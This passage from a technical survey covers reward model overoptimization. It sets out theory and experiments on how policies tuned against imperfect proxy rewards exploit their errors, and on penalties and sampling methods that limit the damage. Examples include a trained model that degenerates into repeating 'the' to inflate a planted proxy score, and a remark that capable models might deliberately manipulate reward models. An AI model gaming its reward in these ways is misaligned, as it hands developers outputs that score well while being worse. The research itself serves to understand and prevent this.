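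Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring inputs with a method used to find jailbreaks. The best input scored 2.24, against an average of about −0.33 for Llama's own texts. But its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, so producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only 0.026. Theorem 1 describes the opposite case, in which the score rises with little divergence. A stronger search might still find a better input.

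More recent evidence is mostly consistent with this. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, used a Skywork-Reward-V2 model to score 5,000 completions of each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. A truncated normal distribution fitted the top 20% of scores with R² of 0.996 and 0.999, and plots for nine further partial answers looked similar. R² is a lenient test here, since a normal curve fitted to all the scores still reached 0.971 and 0.985 even though the scores were visibly skewed.

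These measurements are of proxy scores, and a light-tailed score suggests light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, because heavy tails in V and X could cancel. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, come closer to measuring the error itself. They used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, and examined the scores of right and wrong answers separately. If a response's true value depends only on whether its answer is right, the spread of scores within each group is the spread of the error.

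The fits are mixed. The table shows, for one Skywork model, the share of MATH problems for which a goodness-of-fit test accepted each distribution.

| Distribution | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45% | 23% |
| Skew-normal | 65% | 43% |
| Student-t | 44% | 27% |
| Laplace | 23% | 0% |

Allowing for skew improves the fit much more than allowing for heavy tails does. This is reasonable evidence against heavy tails in the range that 10,000 samples cover.

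Tail estimates are imprecise, though. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) uses a standard shape parameter ξ, which is zero for exponential-type tails and positive for heavy ones. The t⁻³ power law has ξ = 1/3. The standard error of the usual estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of observations in the tail. The top 1% of 5,000 samples gives k = 50 and a standard error of 0.14 at ξ = 0, which is barely small enough to tell an exponential tail from that power law. Using the top 20% reduces the standard error to 0.03, but most of those scores are not extreme. The same paper notes that Kwa and colleagues pooled outputs across queries, which gives a different distribution from the tail for a single prompt.

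The meaning of "tail" also varies between papers. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and estimates how densely they cluster near 1. This estimate is useful for describing a prompt, but bounded scores cannot have a heavy tail in the sense of Theorem 1.

No sample can rule out a rare second source of error. Gui and colleagues prove that mixing in a sufficiently rare heavy-tailed component leaves the observed curve intact but eventually forces true value back to the reference average.

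### From the theorems to a training run

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. In the data of Yano and colleagues, wrong answers had more variable scores than right ones in 16 of 18 combinations of reward model and dataset. Within individual problems, right answers had a higher average score but wrong answers had a wider spread in 71% of cases. If scores are normally distributed, that pattern means best-of-n will tend to select wrong answers once n is large enough, as in the earlier example where bad answers had noisier scores.

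Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give their own counterexample. In it, true value is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and unbiased at every true value, yet selecting ever higher scores drives the average true value to zero. They suspect that some kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though open reward models look light-tailed. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Theorems 1 to 3 do not assume independence, so dependence weakens only the reassuring results.

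The objection that real rewards are bounded is weaker, because errors can grow large before they reach the bound. A model with a finite context window can produce only finitely many texts, so the errors on them have a maximum. But if we cut off the t⁻³ power law at 2,000, moving a probability of 0.001 to errors above 1,000 still raises the mean error by about 1.3, at a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. The limit for bounded errors would allow a rise of about 160 at that divergence.

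An existence proof also does not show whether training would find these policies. In the power-law example, training might never sample one of the one-in-a-billion outputs beyond the threshold. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on training dynamics. They consider it more likely that the proxy score and KL divergence both grow, which could allow real improvement.

Their training experiment shows that a heavy-tailed error can dominate the proxy score when the model can reach it in small steps. They trained Pythia 1B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. They treated a reward model's score as the true value and made the proxy score by adding an artificial error that grew extremely fast with the number of times "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with rather more "the" than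 usual. Later, its outputs were mostly "the", and the proxy score passed a billion.

The experimenters planted this error and extreme scores were easy to reach from ordinary text, so the result is weak evidence of how often learned reward models contain such errors. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this result. But clipping has a drawback when true value is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading system with clipped rewards would receive the same reward for every loss beyond the clipping limit, however large.

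## What changes when the reward model was learned from limited data?

So far the errors could follow any distribution under the reference policy, but a learned reward model's errors depend on which outputs people labeled. If those outputs came from the reference policy, the scores should be fairly accurate for outputs that it often produces and unreliable for outputs that it rarely produces. Huang, Zhan and colleagues attribute overoptimization to this pattern. In their account, as training favors high scores, the policy drifts away from the labeled outputs towards ones that the labels don't cover. They offer this explanation as intuition and do not measure it, but they note that methods which keep collecting feedback on the policy's new outputs reduce the problem.

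Scores can be much noisier for outputs with low reference probability. Suppose people rate outputs directly, each rating has independent noise with standard deviation σ, and an output's score is the average of its ratings. With N ratings in total, an output y with reference probability π_ref(y) receives about N·π_ref(y) of them, so its error has variance of about σ²/(N·π_ref(y)). Out of 10,000 ratings, an output with reference probability 0.1 gets about 1,000 and one with reference probability 0.001 gets about ten, so the standard deviation of the error is about ten times as large for the rarer output.

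Tests on fresh outputs from the reference policy hardly reveal the difference in error between the common output and the rare one. Each output adds its probability times its error variance to the mean squared error, and this product is σ²/N for both. A real reward model also generalizes between similar outputs, so it may score rare outputs more accurately than this simplified analysis suggests, or it may repeat one mistake across many of them.

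### Coverage

Consider a policy π that someone chose before seeing any ratings. The error in its estimated value is the sum of π(y)·X(y) over all outputs, and its variance is

Σ π(y)²·σ²/(N·π_ref(y)) = (σ²/N)·C(π), where C(π) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The coverage coefficient C(π) is the average of the density ratio π/π_ref over π's own outputs. It also equals the average of the squared ratio under π_ref, so C(π) = 1 + 2χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence defined with a factor of ½. A high coefficient means that π_ref covers π's outputs poorly. In this model, N ratings of π_ref's outputs are as informative about π as N/C(π) ratings of π's own outputs.

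| Policy | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 |
| Random choice from the top 1/M of scores | M |
| Best-of-n | n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2 |
| KL-penalized optimum with normal scores, at KL distance D | exp(2D) |
| Always the same output y | 1/π_ref(y) |

Two policies can be the same KL distance from the reference policy and have different coverage. In the earlier worked example, best-of-16 and a KL-penalized policy are both 1.84 nats from the reference policy, but their coverage coefficients are 8.3 and 39. The standard error of the estimated value is therefore more than twice as large for the KL-penalized policy as for best-of-16.

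A policy trained on the scores is not chosen in advance, so it can seek out the errors. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on collected error covers this case too. If ε² is the reward model's mean squared error under π_ref, then every policy satisfies

E_π[|X|] ≤ ε·√C(π).

Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove a version for comparisons, which uses the error in the score difference between an output of π and an output of π_ref. This difference doesn't depend on the scale's arbitrary zero point.

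Some loss from poor coverage is unavoidable. Huang, Block and colleagues show this for any selection method and any achievable coverage level C of at least 16. In each case, there is a reward model with mean squared error ε² under which the method falls short of some policy with coverage coefficient at most C by at least ¼·ε√C. With ε = 0.05 and C = 16, the shortfall is at least 0.05. Extra computation cannot remove it, because the scores do not contain the missing information.

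### Why the chi-squared penalty fits

The bound on collected error gives a guaranteed minimum for the true value of any policy. Since ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2,

E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − ε√C(π) ≥ E_π[U] − β·C(π)/2 − ε²/(2β).

The term β·C(π)/2 equals β·χ² + β/2, so the right-hand side is the chi-squared-penalized objective minus a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. Maximizing that objective so selects the policy with the highest guaranteed value. This approach of lowering an option's score when its value is uncertain is called pessimism in research on learning from a fixed dataset.

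Now compare the resulting policy with any other policy π*. Its guaranteed value is at least as high as that of π*, and the scores understate π* by at most ε√C(π*). Its regret relative to π* is therefore at most

ε√C(π*) + β·C(π*)/2 + ε²/(2β).

Setting β = ε/√C(π*) makes the bound 2ε√C(π*), which is eight times the unavoidable loss. The only coverage term in the bound is that of π*, because the penalty already accounts for the trained policy's coverage.

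The same argument for KL gives a weaker result. The inequality behind the KL limit in the previous section is

E_π[X] ≤ β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·log E_{π_ref}[exp(X/β)],

and a small mean squared error does not keep the last term small. Suppose the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million output by 1 and is right about everything else. With β = 0.05, the last term is 0.31, while the corresponding chi-squared term, ε²/(2β), is 0.00001.

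### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues turn this idea into a training method, chi-squared preference optimization or χPO, by changing one line of direct preference optimization (DPO). Both methods work from pairs in which people preferred answer a to answer b, and both maximize the sum over pairs of

log σ(β·[φ(z(a)) − φ(z(b))]),

where z is the density ratio. DPO uses φ(z) = log z, and χPO uses φ(z) = z + log z. The quantity β·φ(z) acts as an implied score, so training the policy also fits a reward model. χPO additionally clips the difference between implied scores to twice the range of true rewards.

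The derivative of the mixed penalty is z + log z, so a high score raises an answer's ratio much less than it does under DPO. The KL part of the penalty keeps every probability above zero, and its weight γ can be any number greater than zero and at most one without changing the guarantee.

In the proof, Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that the trained policy maximizes the mixed-penalty objective under its own implied scores. The argument above then applies, with a mean squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N labeled pairs. With a suitable β, the regret relative to π* is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

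B·exp(2R)·√(C(π*)·log(|Π|/δ)/N).

Here R is the range of true rewards, B is a bound on differences between implied scores, and |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce. Halving the regret takes four times as many labels, and doubling the comparison policy's coverage coefficient doubles the number needed. For DPO, the number of labels needed generally depends on the worst coverage among the candidate policies, even when the reference data cover a good policy well.

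The earlier example with one safe answer and two rare ones shows how limited data can produce the error that DPO then exploits. Each rare answer has reference probability 1/(2N). With N = 1,000 labeled pairs, there is a 13.5% chance that no pair contains either of them. The data then can't show which rare answer is good, so the fitted scores may favor the bad one, and no method can guarantee finding the good one. The coverage coefficient is 2 for always giving the safe answer and 2,000 for always giving one of the rare answers, so χPO is guaranteed to come close to the safe answer.

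DPO with β below 1/(2 log N), about 0.07 here, puts at least half the probability on the overrated rare answer and lowers the probability of every answer the labelers saw, including those they preferred. Several research groups have observed DPO doing this in practice.

In this example, however, DPO gives the safe answer 94% of the probability with the larger β found earlier. Huang, Zhan and colleagues use a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails for every β.

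They also examine a popular fix that adds a supervised term, E_{π_ref}[log π], to the DPO objective. Up to a constant, this term is a forward KL penalty. They prove that the modified method can still fail unless the set of possible policies is convex, a condition that language models do not meet. This agrees with the earlier finding that forward KL does little to keep probability away from rare, overrated outputs.

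The guarantee for χPO has demanding assumptions:

- **Realizability.** The model must be able to represent the policy that is optimal for the true reward under the mixed penalty.
- **Bounded rewards.** Both the true rewards and the differences between implied scores must have known limits. Clipping can enforce the second.
- **A well-chosen β.** The best β depends on C(π*), which developers do not know. With a β chosen without that knowledge, the regret grows with C(π*) instead of its square root.
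- **Bradley–Terry preferences.** For more general preferences, Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee based on the coverage of a single policy.

The factor exp(2R) is also large. If R = 5, it is about 22,000, and the bound is vacuous for any realistic number of labels. The factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which people nearly always choose the same output when two scores are far apart, so their labels carry little information about the size of the gap. The theorem is better evidence about how regret depends on coverage than about the regret of a particular model.

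### Best-of-n with too many draws

Huang, Block and colleagues ask the same question about choosing among samples from a fixed model. They take the reward model and its mean squared error ε² as given. Once n exceeds a constant times C(π*)·log(R/ε), they bound the regret of best-of-n, up to a constant, by

R·C(π*)·log(R/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first term reflects the chance that no draw is as good as an output from π*, and it shrinks with more draws. The second term grows with n because best-of-n has a coverage coefficient of about n/2, so the average error on its outputs can be as large as about ε√(n/2).

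The regret of best-of-n can actually grow with n. Suppose every answer is worth 1 and scores 1, except that one in a thousand is worth nothing and scores slightly above 1. The mean squared error is only about 0.001, but the chance of returning a worthless answer is 1% for best-of-10, 63% for best-of-1,000 and 99% for best-of-5,000. At n = 1,000, ε√n is about 1, close to the actual regret of 0.63. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that for each sufficiently large n there is a problem with regret of about ε√n, up to logarithmic factors, even though π* has good coverage. This is a worst-case result, and on other problems best-of-n can keep improving as n grows.

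Choosing the best n balances the two terms, but the regret then shrinks only like ε^(2/3), while the unavoidable loss shrinks like ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001 before constants. A matching lower bound shows that no choice of n avoids the slower rate on every problem. Because n controls both how widely to search and how much to guard against errors, sampling more answers to find a good one also makes it more likely that an overrated answer gets the top score.

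Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It samples approximately from the chi-squared-penalized optimum without any training:

1. Draw n outputs from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c for which the weights w = max((U − c)/β, 0) average one over the draws.
3. Draw n more outputs, and accept each with probability w/w_max, where w_max is the weight of the highest possible score.
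4. Return the first accepted output, or one further unfiltered draw if none is accepted.

For example, suppose β = 1, the highest possible score is 3, and the first draws score 0, 1, 2 and 3. The cutoff is ⅔ because it gives weights of 0, ⅓, 4⁄3 and 7⁄3, which average one. New outputs with these scores are accepted with probabilities 0, 1⁄7, 4⁄7 and 1, whereas best-of-n would accept only the top score.

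With enough draws, the regret is at most a constant times

ε√C(π*) + β·C(π*) + ε²/β,

and β = ε/√C(π*) again brings it down to the order of ε√C(π*). The number of draws no longer appears, so drawing more outputs cannot make the guarantee worse. The actual quality can still fall with n if it started out above the guarantee. The method needs roughly R/β draws, up to a logarithm. The same accept-or-reject procedure for the KL-penalized optimum can need about exp(R/β), which is 485 million when R/β = 20.

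Best-of-n can sometimes avoid the slower rate. If no output is more than C_∞ times as likely under π* as under π_ref, about C_∞·log(R/ε) draws reduce its regret to order ε√C_∞, up to a logarithmic factor. For questions with right and wrong answers, suppose π* samples only the right ones, in proportion to their probabilities under π_ref. Every right answer then has the same density ratio, so C_∞ equals C(π*), and well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal. Huang, Block and colleagues suspect this is why their sampler's advantage over best-of-n was often statistically insignificant in tests on such questions.

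### Measuring success by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n than Block's earlier work did, because they measure success differently. They use the win rate, which is the probability that a policy's output has a higher true value than an output of the reference policy, with ties counting half. They also compare pairs of outputs to measure the reward model's error. Apart from ties, this pairwise error p is the share of pairs of reference outputs that the scores put in the wrong order.

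They argue that this matches practice better. People usually supply comparisons, so the size of the true value may have little meaning. Doubling every score also changes the mean squared error, even though best-of-n still selects the same outputs.

Let E_M be the share of π*'s probability that lies above a cap of M times the reference probability. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n's win-rate regret is at most a constant times

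n·p·log(1/p) + E_M, with M = n/log(1/p).

They also prove that no method can guarantee less than a constant times the smallest value of M·p + E_M over all M. Best-of-n with the right n is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors.

This does not conflict with the earlier lower bound, because win rate and expected value weight rare outputs differently. Suppose one policy always returns an answer at the 99th percentile, worth 1, and another always returns an answer at the 99.99th percentile, worth 10. Their win rates are 0.99 and 0.9999, so the first policy's regret relative to the second is about 0.01 by win rate and 9 by expected value. Lower bounds for expected value rely on such rare, valuable outputs, and missing them barely lowers win rate.

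Win rate ignores how bad a loss is, so a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one can each count as a single loss. This makes the result less reassuring where a few outputs could do great harm, because a policy with a high win rate may still have a low expected value.

Even by win rate, best-of-n gets worse when n is too large. Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the top-scoring 1/M of the n draws, which approximates the policy with a density ratio capped at M. The regret is at most a constant times E_M + M·p + 1/n, a bound that only falls as n grows. In the example with one worthless answer in a thousand, choosing from the top tenth returns a worthless answer about 1% of the time, no matter how many draws there are.

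By this measure, the chi-squared sampler can do much worse than the top-1/M rule. For any factor, Sriraman and Block construct a problem in which the sampler's win-rate regret at the best β is at least that many times the rule's regret at the best M. The chi-squared weights depend on the sizes of the score gaps, but a small pairwise error guarantees only that most pairs are in the right order.

### Softer selection with a learned reward model

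Soft best-of-n separates search from caution in another way, with its temperature T. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* bounds its regret relative to always returning a truly best answer. The analysis converts proxy scores and true values to percentiles under the reference policy, so both run from 0 to 1. Let C_U and C_V be one over the reference probability of the top-scored outputs and of the truly best outputs. The regret is at most

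√ε_T·(√C_U + √C_V) + √(2·log(1 + (C_U − 1)/n)) + T·log C_V,

where ε_T = T·log E_{π_ref}[exp(X²/T)].

At a high temperature, ε_T is close to the mean squared error. As T falls to zero, ε_T rises to the largest squared error on any output. Lowering the temperature reduces the last term, which is the loss from selecting too softly, but exposes the policy to the worst errors. Some positive temperature can give a better bound than plain best-of-n, but plain best-of-n has the better bound when the reward model is perfect.

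This bound for plain best-of-n decreases as n grows, whereas the bound of Huang, Block and colleagues eventually increases. The two are compatible because this bound depends on the largest error and theirs depends on the average error. In the example with the worthless answers, the largest error is about 1, so no bound based on it can rule out total failure.

The limiting bound is also loose. With unlimited draws, plain best-of-n returns a top-scored output, and a direct argument bounds its regret by twice the largest error. The limiting bound is never lower than that, because C_U and C_V are both at least one. It is almost uninformative for long answers, where the single best output may have a tiny reference probability.

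The paper's experiment agrees with its qualitative prediction. A small language model, OLMo-2 1B, answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and another language model judged the answers. With a weak reward model, the answers selected by plain best-of-n became less harmless at large n, and a suitable temperature reduced this decline. Scores with this reward model differed by only a few hundredths of the normalized scale.

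### Where KL does as well

KL's weakness in the argument above was the term β·log E_{π_ref}[exp(X/β)], which rare large errors can inflate. If the errors are normal with mean zero and variance ε², this term is exactly ε²/(2β), the same as for chi-squared. With the best β, the regret of the KL-penalized optimum is then at most

2ε·√(2·KL(π*‖π_ref)).

This is lower than the chi-squared bound of 2ε√C(π*), because the KL divergence never exceeds log C(π*). The case for the chi-squared penalty therefore depends on errors being small on average but large on rare outputs. If errors are normal, the milder KL penalty is enough.

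Jain and colleagues prove a related result for soft best-of-n, which approaches the KL-penalized optimum as n grows. With normal errors and T = ε/√C(π*), the method's regret is at most on the order of ε√C(π*). But the bound requires n, the number of draws, to grow exponentially with 1/T. For rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and C(π*) = 4, this means billions of draws.

Other results favorable to KL concern the penalized objective E_π[V] − β·KL(π‖π_ref). Let π_V be the policy that maximizes it and π_U the policy that maximizes the same objective with the proxy score in place of V. The shortfall of π_U is exactly β·KL(π_U‖π_V), and for small errors this is about

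Var_π(X)/(2β),

where the variance runs over the policy's own outputs. The loss depends on the square of the error because π_V is at a maximum, where small movements cost little. With β = 0.1 and a typical error of 0.02, the shortfall is only 0.002. Since the squared error shrinks like 1/N, so does the shortfall, compared with 1/√N in the theorem for χPO.

Wu and colleagues credit Zhao and co-workers with proving such fast rates for KL, both with new data and with a fixed dataset that covers a single policy. Their own analysis extends the result for new data to many f-divergences. In each round, the method draws one answer from the current policy and one from the previous policy, asks which is better, and refits the reward model. It then adds a bonus to uncertain scores, so that the next policy will try those answers. The total shortfall after t rounds grows in proportion to

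(K_f/β)·log t.

The divergence affects only the constant K_f, the sensitivity described earlier. The theorem does not cover pure chi-squared because that divergence can reduce an answer's probability to zero.

Two penalties can share the rate log t and still need very different numbers of labels, because their constants K_f can differ greatly. K_f is 1 for KL, but for forward KL it is the largest density ratio that an optimal policy can have, which was about 571 in the earlier example with three outputs.

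The fast rates also describe a different objective from the χPO theorem. A policy that is nearly optimal for the penalized objective may fall well short in true value, since the penalty itself holds it back. If the penalized shortfall is k/(βN) for some constant k, the regret in true value relative to π* is at most

β·KL(π*‖π_ref) + k/(βN).

The best β is proportional to 1/√N, which makes the regret proportional to 1/√N as well. The advantage in rate disappears.

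The value of k can also change as β shrinks, because it depends on the reward model's errors on the policy's own outputs, and the KL-penalized optimum can make an output up to exp(R/β) times as likely as before. A smaller β can therefore move the policy to outputs that a fixed dataset's labels barely cover. If new labels are collected in every round, however, an overrated answer that gains probability soon receives labels that correct its score.

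This difference explains why Wu and colleagues can add a bonus for uncertainty, while Huang, Zhan and colleagues in effect subtract a penalty for it. Trying an uncertain answer is useful if someone will judge the result before the next update. A developer who trains against a frozen reward model, or runs best-of-n with one, gets no such feedback, so the relevant analyses are those based on the coverage of the original data.

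## How does true quality change as optimization increases?

Worst-case bounds don't show how quality changes in ordinary training and sampling. In most experiments the outputs improve at first, and in many they later get worse. Measuring this change with human raters is expensive because each level of optimization needs many ratings, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a second reward model in place of the raters.

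This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a GPT-3 language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the outputs with both reward models. Because the gold score is by definition the true value V here, they could compute each proxy's error on every output.

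The design leaves out human labeling mistakes, such as choosing an answer that only appears to do what the labeler wanted. Gao and colleagues also warn that different reward models' scores are substantially correlated, so a proxy's scores may match a gold model's more closely than they would match people's judgments.

### Two fitted curves

Write d for the square root of the KL distance from the reference policy. Two formulas fit the true value, measured from its starting level:

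- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. In both formulas, α drives the rise and β the fall. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d.

| Method | Peak at d = | Height of peak | Back to the starting level at d = |
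|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β·exp(α/β − 1) | exp(α/β) |

Best-of-n loses all its gains in true quality at four times the KL distance at which its quality peaks, and reinforcement learning loses all of its gains at about 7.4 times the KL distance of its own peak.

These distances correspond to very different numbers of draws. With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, true quality under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 147 draws. It returns to its starting level at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million draws. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it from 147 draws to 24 million. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore move the peak beyond the number of draws a developer would pay for.

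Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several on their data, so a good fit to that data is only weak evidence. The best-of-n formula has stronger support because they chose it using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted new results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats) well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training, though the alternatives they tried fitted worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, so the formulas predict true value but not how much the proxy overstates it.

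The KL distance on the horizontal axis can also be overstated. Wahi notes that the usual expression for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, is in general only an upper bound. If the top-scored answer to a prompt has a reference probability of 0.001, the distance never exceeds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, no matter how many samples are drawn. The gap between the bound and the true distance matters mainly for prompts with short answers.

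### Larger reward models and more labels

True quality peaked higher with larger proxy reward models. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all sizes and let only β fall. With α fixed at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak by about a third and moves it from 7 to 20 nats.

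More labels also helped, but the coefficients showed no clear trend as the number of labels grew. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The experimenters suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of model size or amount of data, and found weak support for this.

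The size of the language model mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both.

### KL distance and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL distance than best-of-n to produce the same rise and later fall in true value. Best-of-n only picks among the reference policy's outputs, so its distance grows with log n. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy the last step produced, and without a KL penalty the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when true value was plotted against proxy score.

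The PPO runs were therefore far from the KL-penalized optimum, which scores at least as high as best-of-n at the same KL distance. Much of their KL distance came from changes that raised the score only a little, so a theorem about the exact optimum describes these runs only loosely.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty, then tested several penalty strengths on one pairing of a policy and a reward model, each with 1.2 billion parameters. At a given KL distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the true value. It affected true value much as stopping early would, because the run settled at a smaller distance on the same curve of true value against distance.

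At equal KL distance, the penalty therefore increased how much the proxy score overstated true quality. If proxy gains had converted into true gains at a constant rate, the extra score would have brought extra quality, but the study found no improvement. This is the study's most direct evidence on whether a divergence penalty protects against a reward model's errors. It suggests that the penalty limited how far the policy moved without changing what it learned along the way.

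The evidence is narrow, however, and Gao and colleagues say the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also has its own penalty, which discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version. This penalty slowed the growth of the KL distance and seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

### Why independent noise cannot explain the fall

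Independent normal noise reduces the gain from selecting high scores but, as shown earlier, never turns it into a loss. Gao and colleagues therefore rule out such noise, the simplest model of their data, because their gold scores fell while their proxy scores rose.

The KL-penalized optimum shows what that structure has to be. Let s = 1/β, where β is now the penalty strength again. Differentiating the average true value under π ∝ π_ref·exp(sU) gives

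dE_π[V]/ds = Cov_π(U, V) = Var_π(V) + Cov_π(X, V),

where the variance and covariances run over the outputs that the policy currently produces. Independent errors stay independent as s grows, so the last term is zero and the true value cannot fall. It falls only when the errors count against good outputs strongly enough to outweigh the variance of true value, so that among the policy's current outputs the higher-scored ones are worse.

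The reward model's accuracy on the reference policy's outputs determines only the first part of the curve. The covariance can be strongly positive at first and turn negative once the policy produces different outputs.

Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients in a similar way. They attribute the gap between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold scores to ordinary noise, which reduces the gain at every stage. They attribute most of the β term to errors that appear outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model may give higher scores to longer answers without limit, and optimization then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. They did not examine the errors directly to test this interpretation. They also caution that the laws might not hold for more capable models that could deliberately manipulate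 a reward model.

If this account is right, fresh labels should help with the second kind of error but not the first. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each. If the coefficients stay the same and distances add up, the final true value is

k·(d/k)·(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

Four stages would give about 2.4 times the gain of a single stage at the distance where the single stage would peak. This is an extrapolation, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

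### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimization (DPO), even though it has no separate reward model. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 judged the model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

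Under all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL distance increased. With weak penalties, most of the largest models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, and further training made them worse while their KL distance kept growing. The smallest models began to decline almost at once. IPO declined least, but this may be partly because its KL distance grew less at the same penalty strength.

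Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the first formula. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but don't settle its exact form.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the training objective, which very different policies can minimize equally well. Suppose three possible answers are equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain only two comparisons. One labeler preferred the first answer to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. The DPO loss is then smallest whenever the first two answers have equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50% therefore has the same loss as one that gives each of them 1% and puts 98% on the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial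 task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

During training, a drop in the likelihood of the preferred answers in the data does not by itself show that quality is declining. The average drop in their log-probability approximates the forward KL divergence from the reference policy, and win rates rose as this quantity grew, then fell as it grew further. A length penalty did not remove this rise and fall.

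### Finding the peak

Khalaf and colleagues call the point beyond which further optimization lowers the true reward the hacking threshold. To find it, they convert proxy scores to percentiles under the reference policy. Let r(u) be the average true value of outputs at percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and setting the derivative of its average true value to zero gives the condition for a peak:

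∫₀¹ r(u)·(1 + n log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0.

For example, let r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰. True value then rises with the score up to about the 95th percentile and falls to zero at the top. The average true value of best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100). This is 0.49 for one draw and peaks at 0.82 for ten draws, but a fault confined to the top 5% of scores brings it back to 0.49 for a hundred.

If r turns at most once, its slopes at the two ends determine how true value changes as optimization increases. True value rises to a peak and then falls if r rises at the bottom and falls at the top. It dips and then recovers if r falls at the bottom and rises at the top. If r rises at both ends, true value only rises, and if r falls at both ends, true value only falls. True value can turn more than once if r does, as the earlier example of a scoring glitch showed.

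The HedgeTune algorithm solves the condition numerically, using a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It also works for soft best-of-n and for best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws a random number of outputs. With percentile scores, best-of-Poisson's KL distance is within 0.007 nats of the KL-penalized optimum's at the same average score. Its true reward still peaked and then fell, as best-of-n's did, so a nearly optimal trade-off between score and KL distance did not prevent the decline.

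Khalaf and colleagues also tested HedgeTune on learned reward models. They trained small proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger reward model, and in some runs 25% of the labels were wrong. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where true reward peaked and then fell, HedgeTune found the peak.

The method needs true scores for a sample of outputs, including enough near the top to show where r changes direction. If r changes direction more than once, solving the condition can also give a trough or a lower peak in the true value. Comparing the true value at several values of n avoids this and takes little extra work. Khalaf and colleagues note that an ordinary search over settings also finds a good operating point.

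### Newer models

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true gain that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. This peak gain grew linearly with √log M. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

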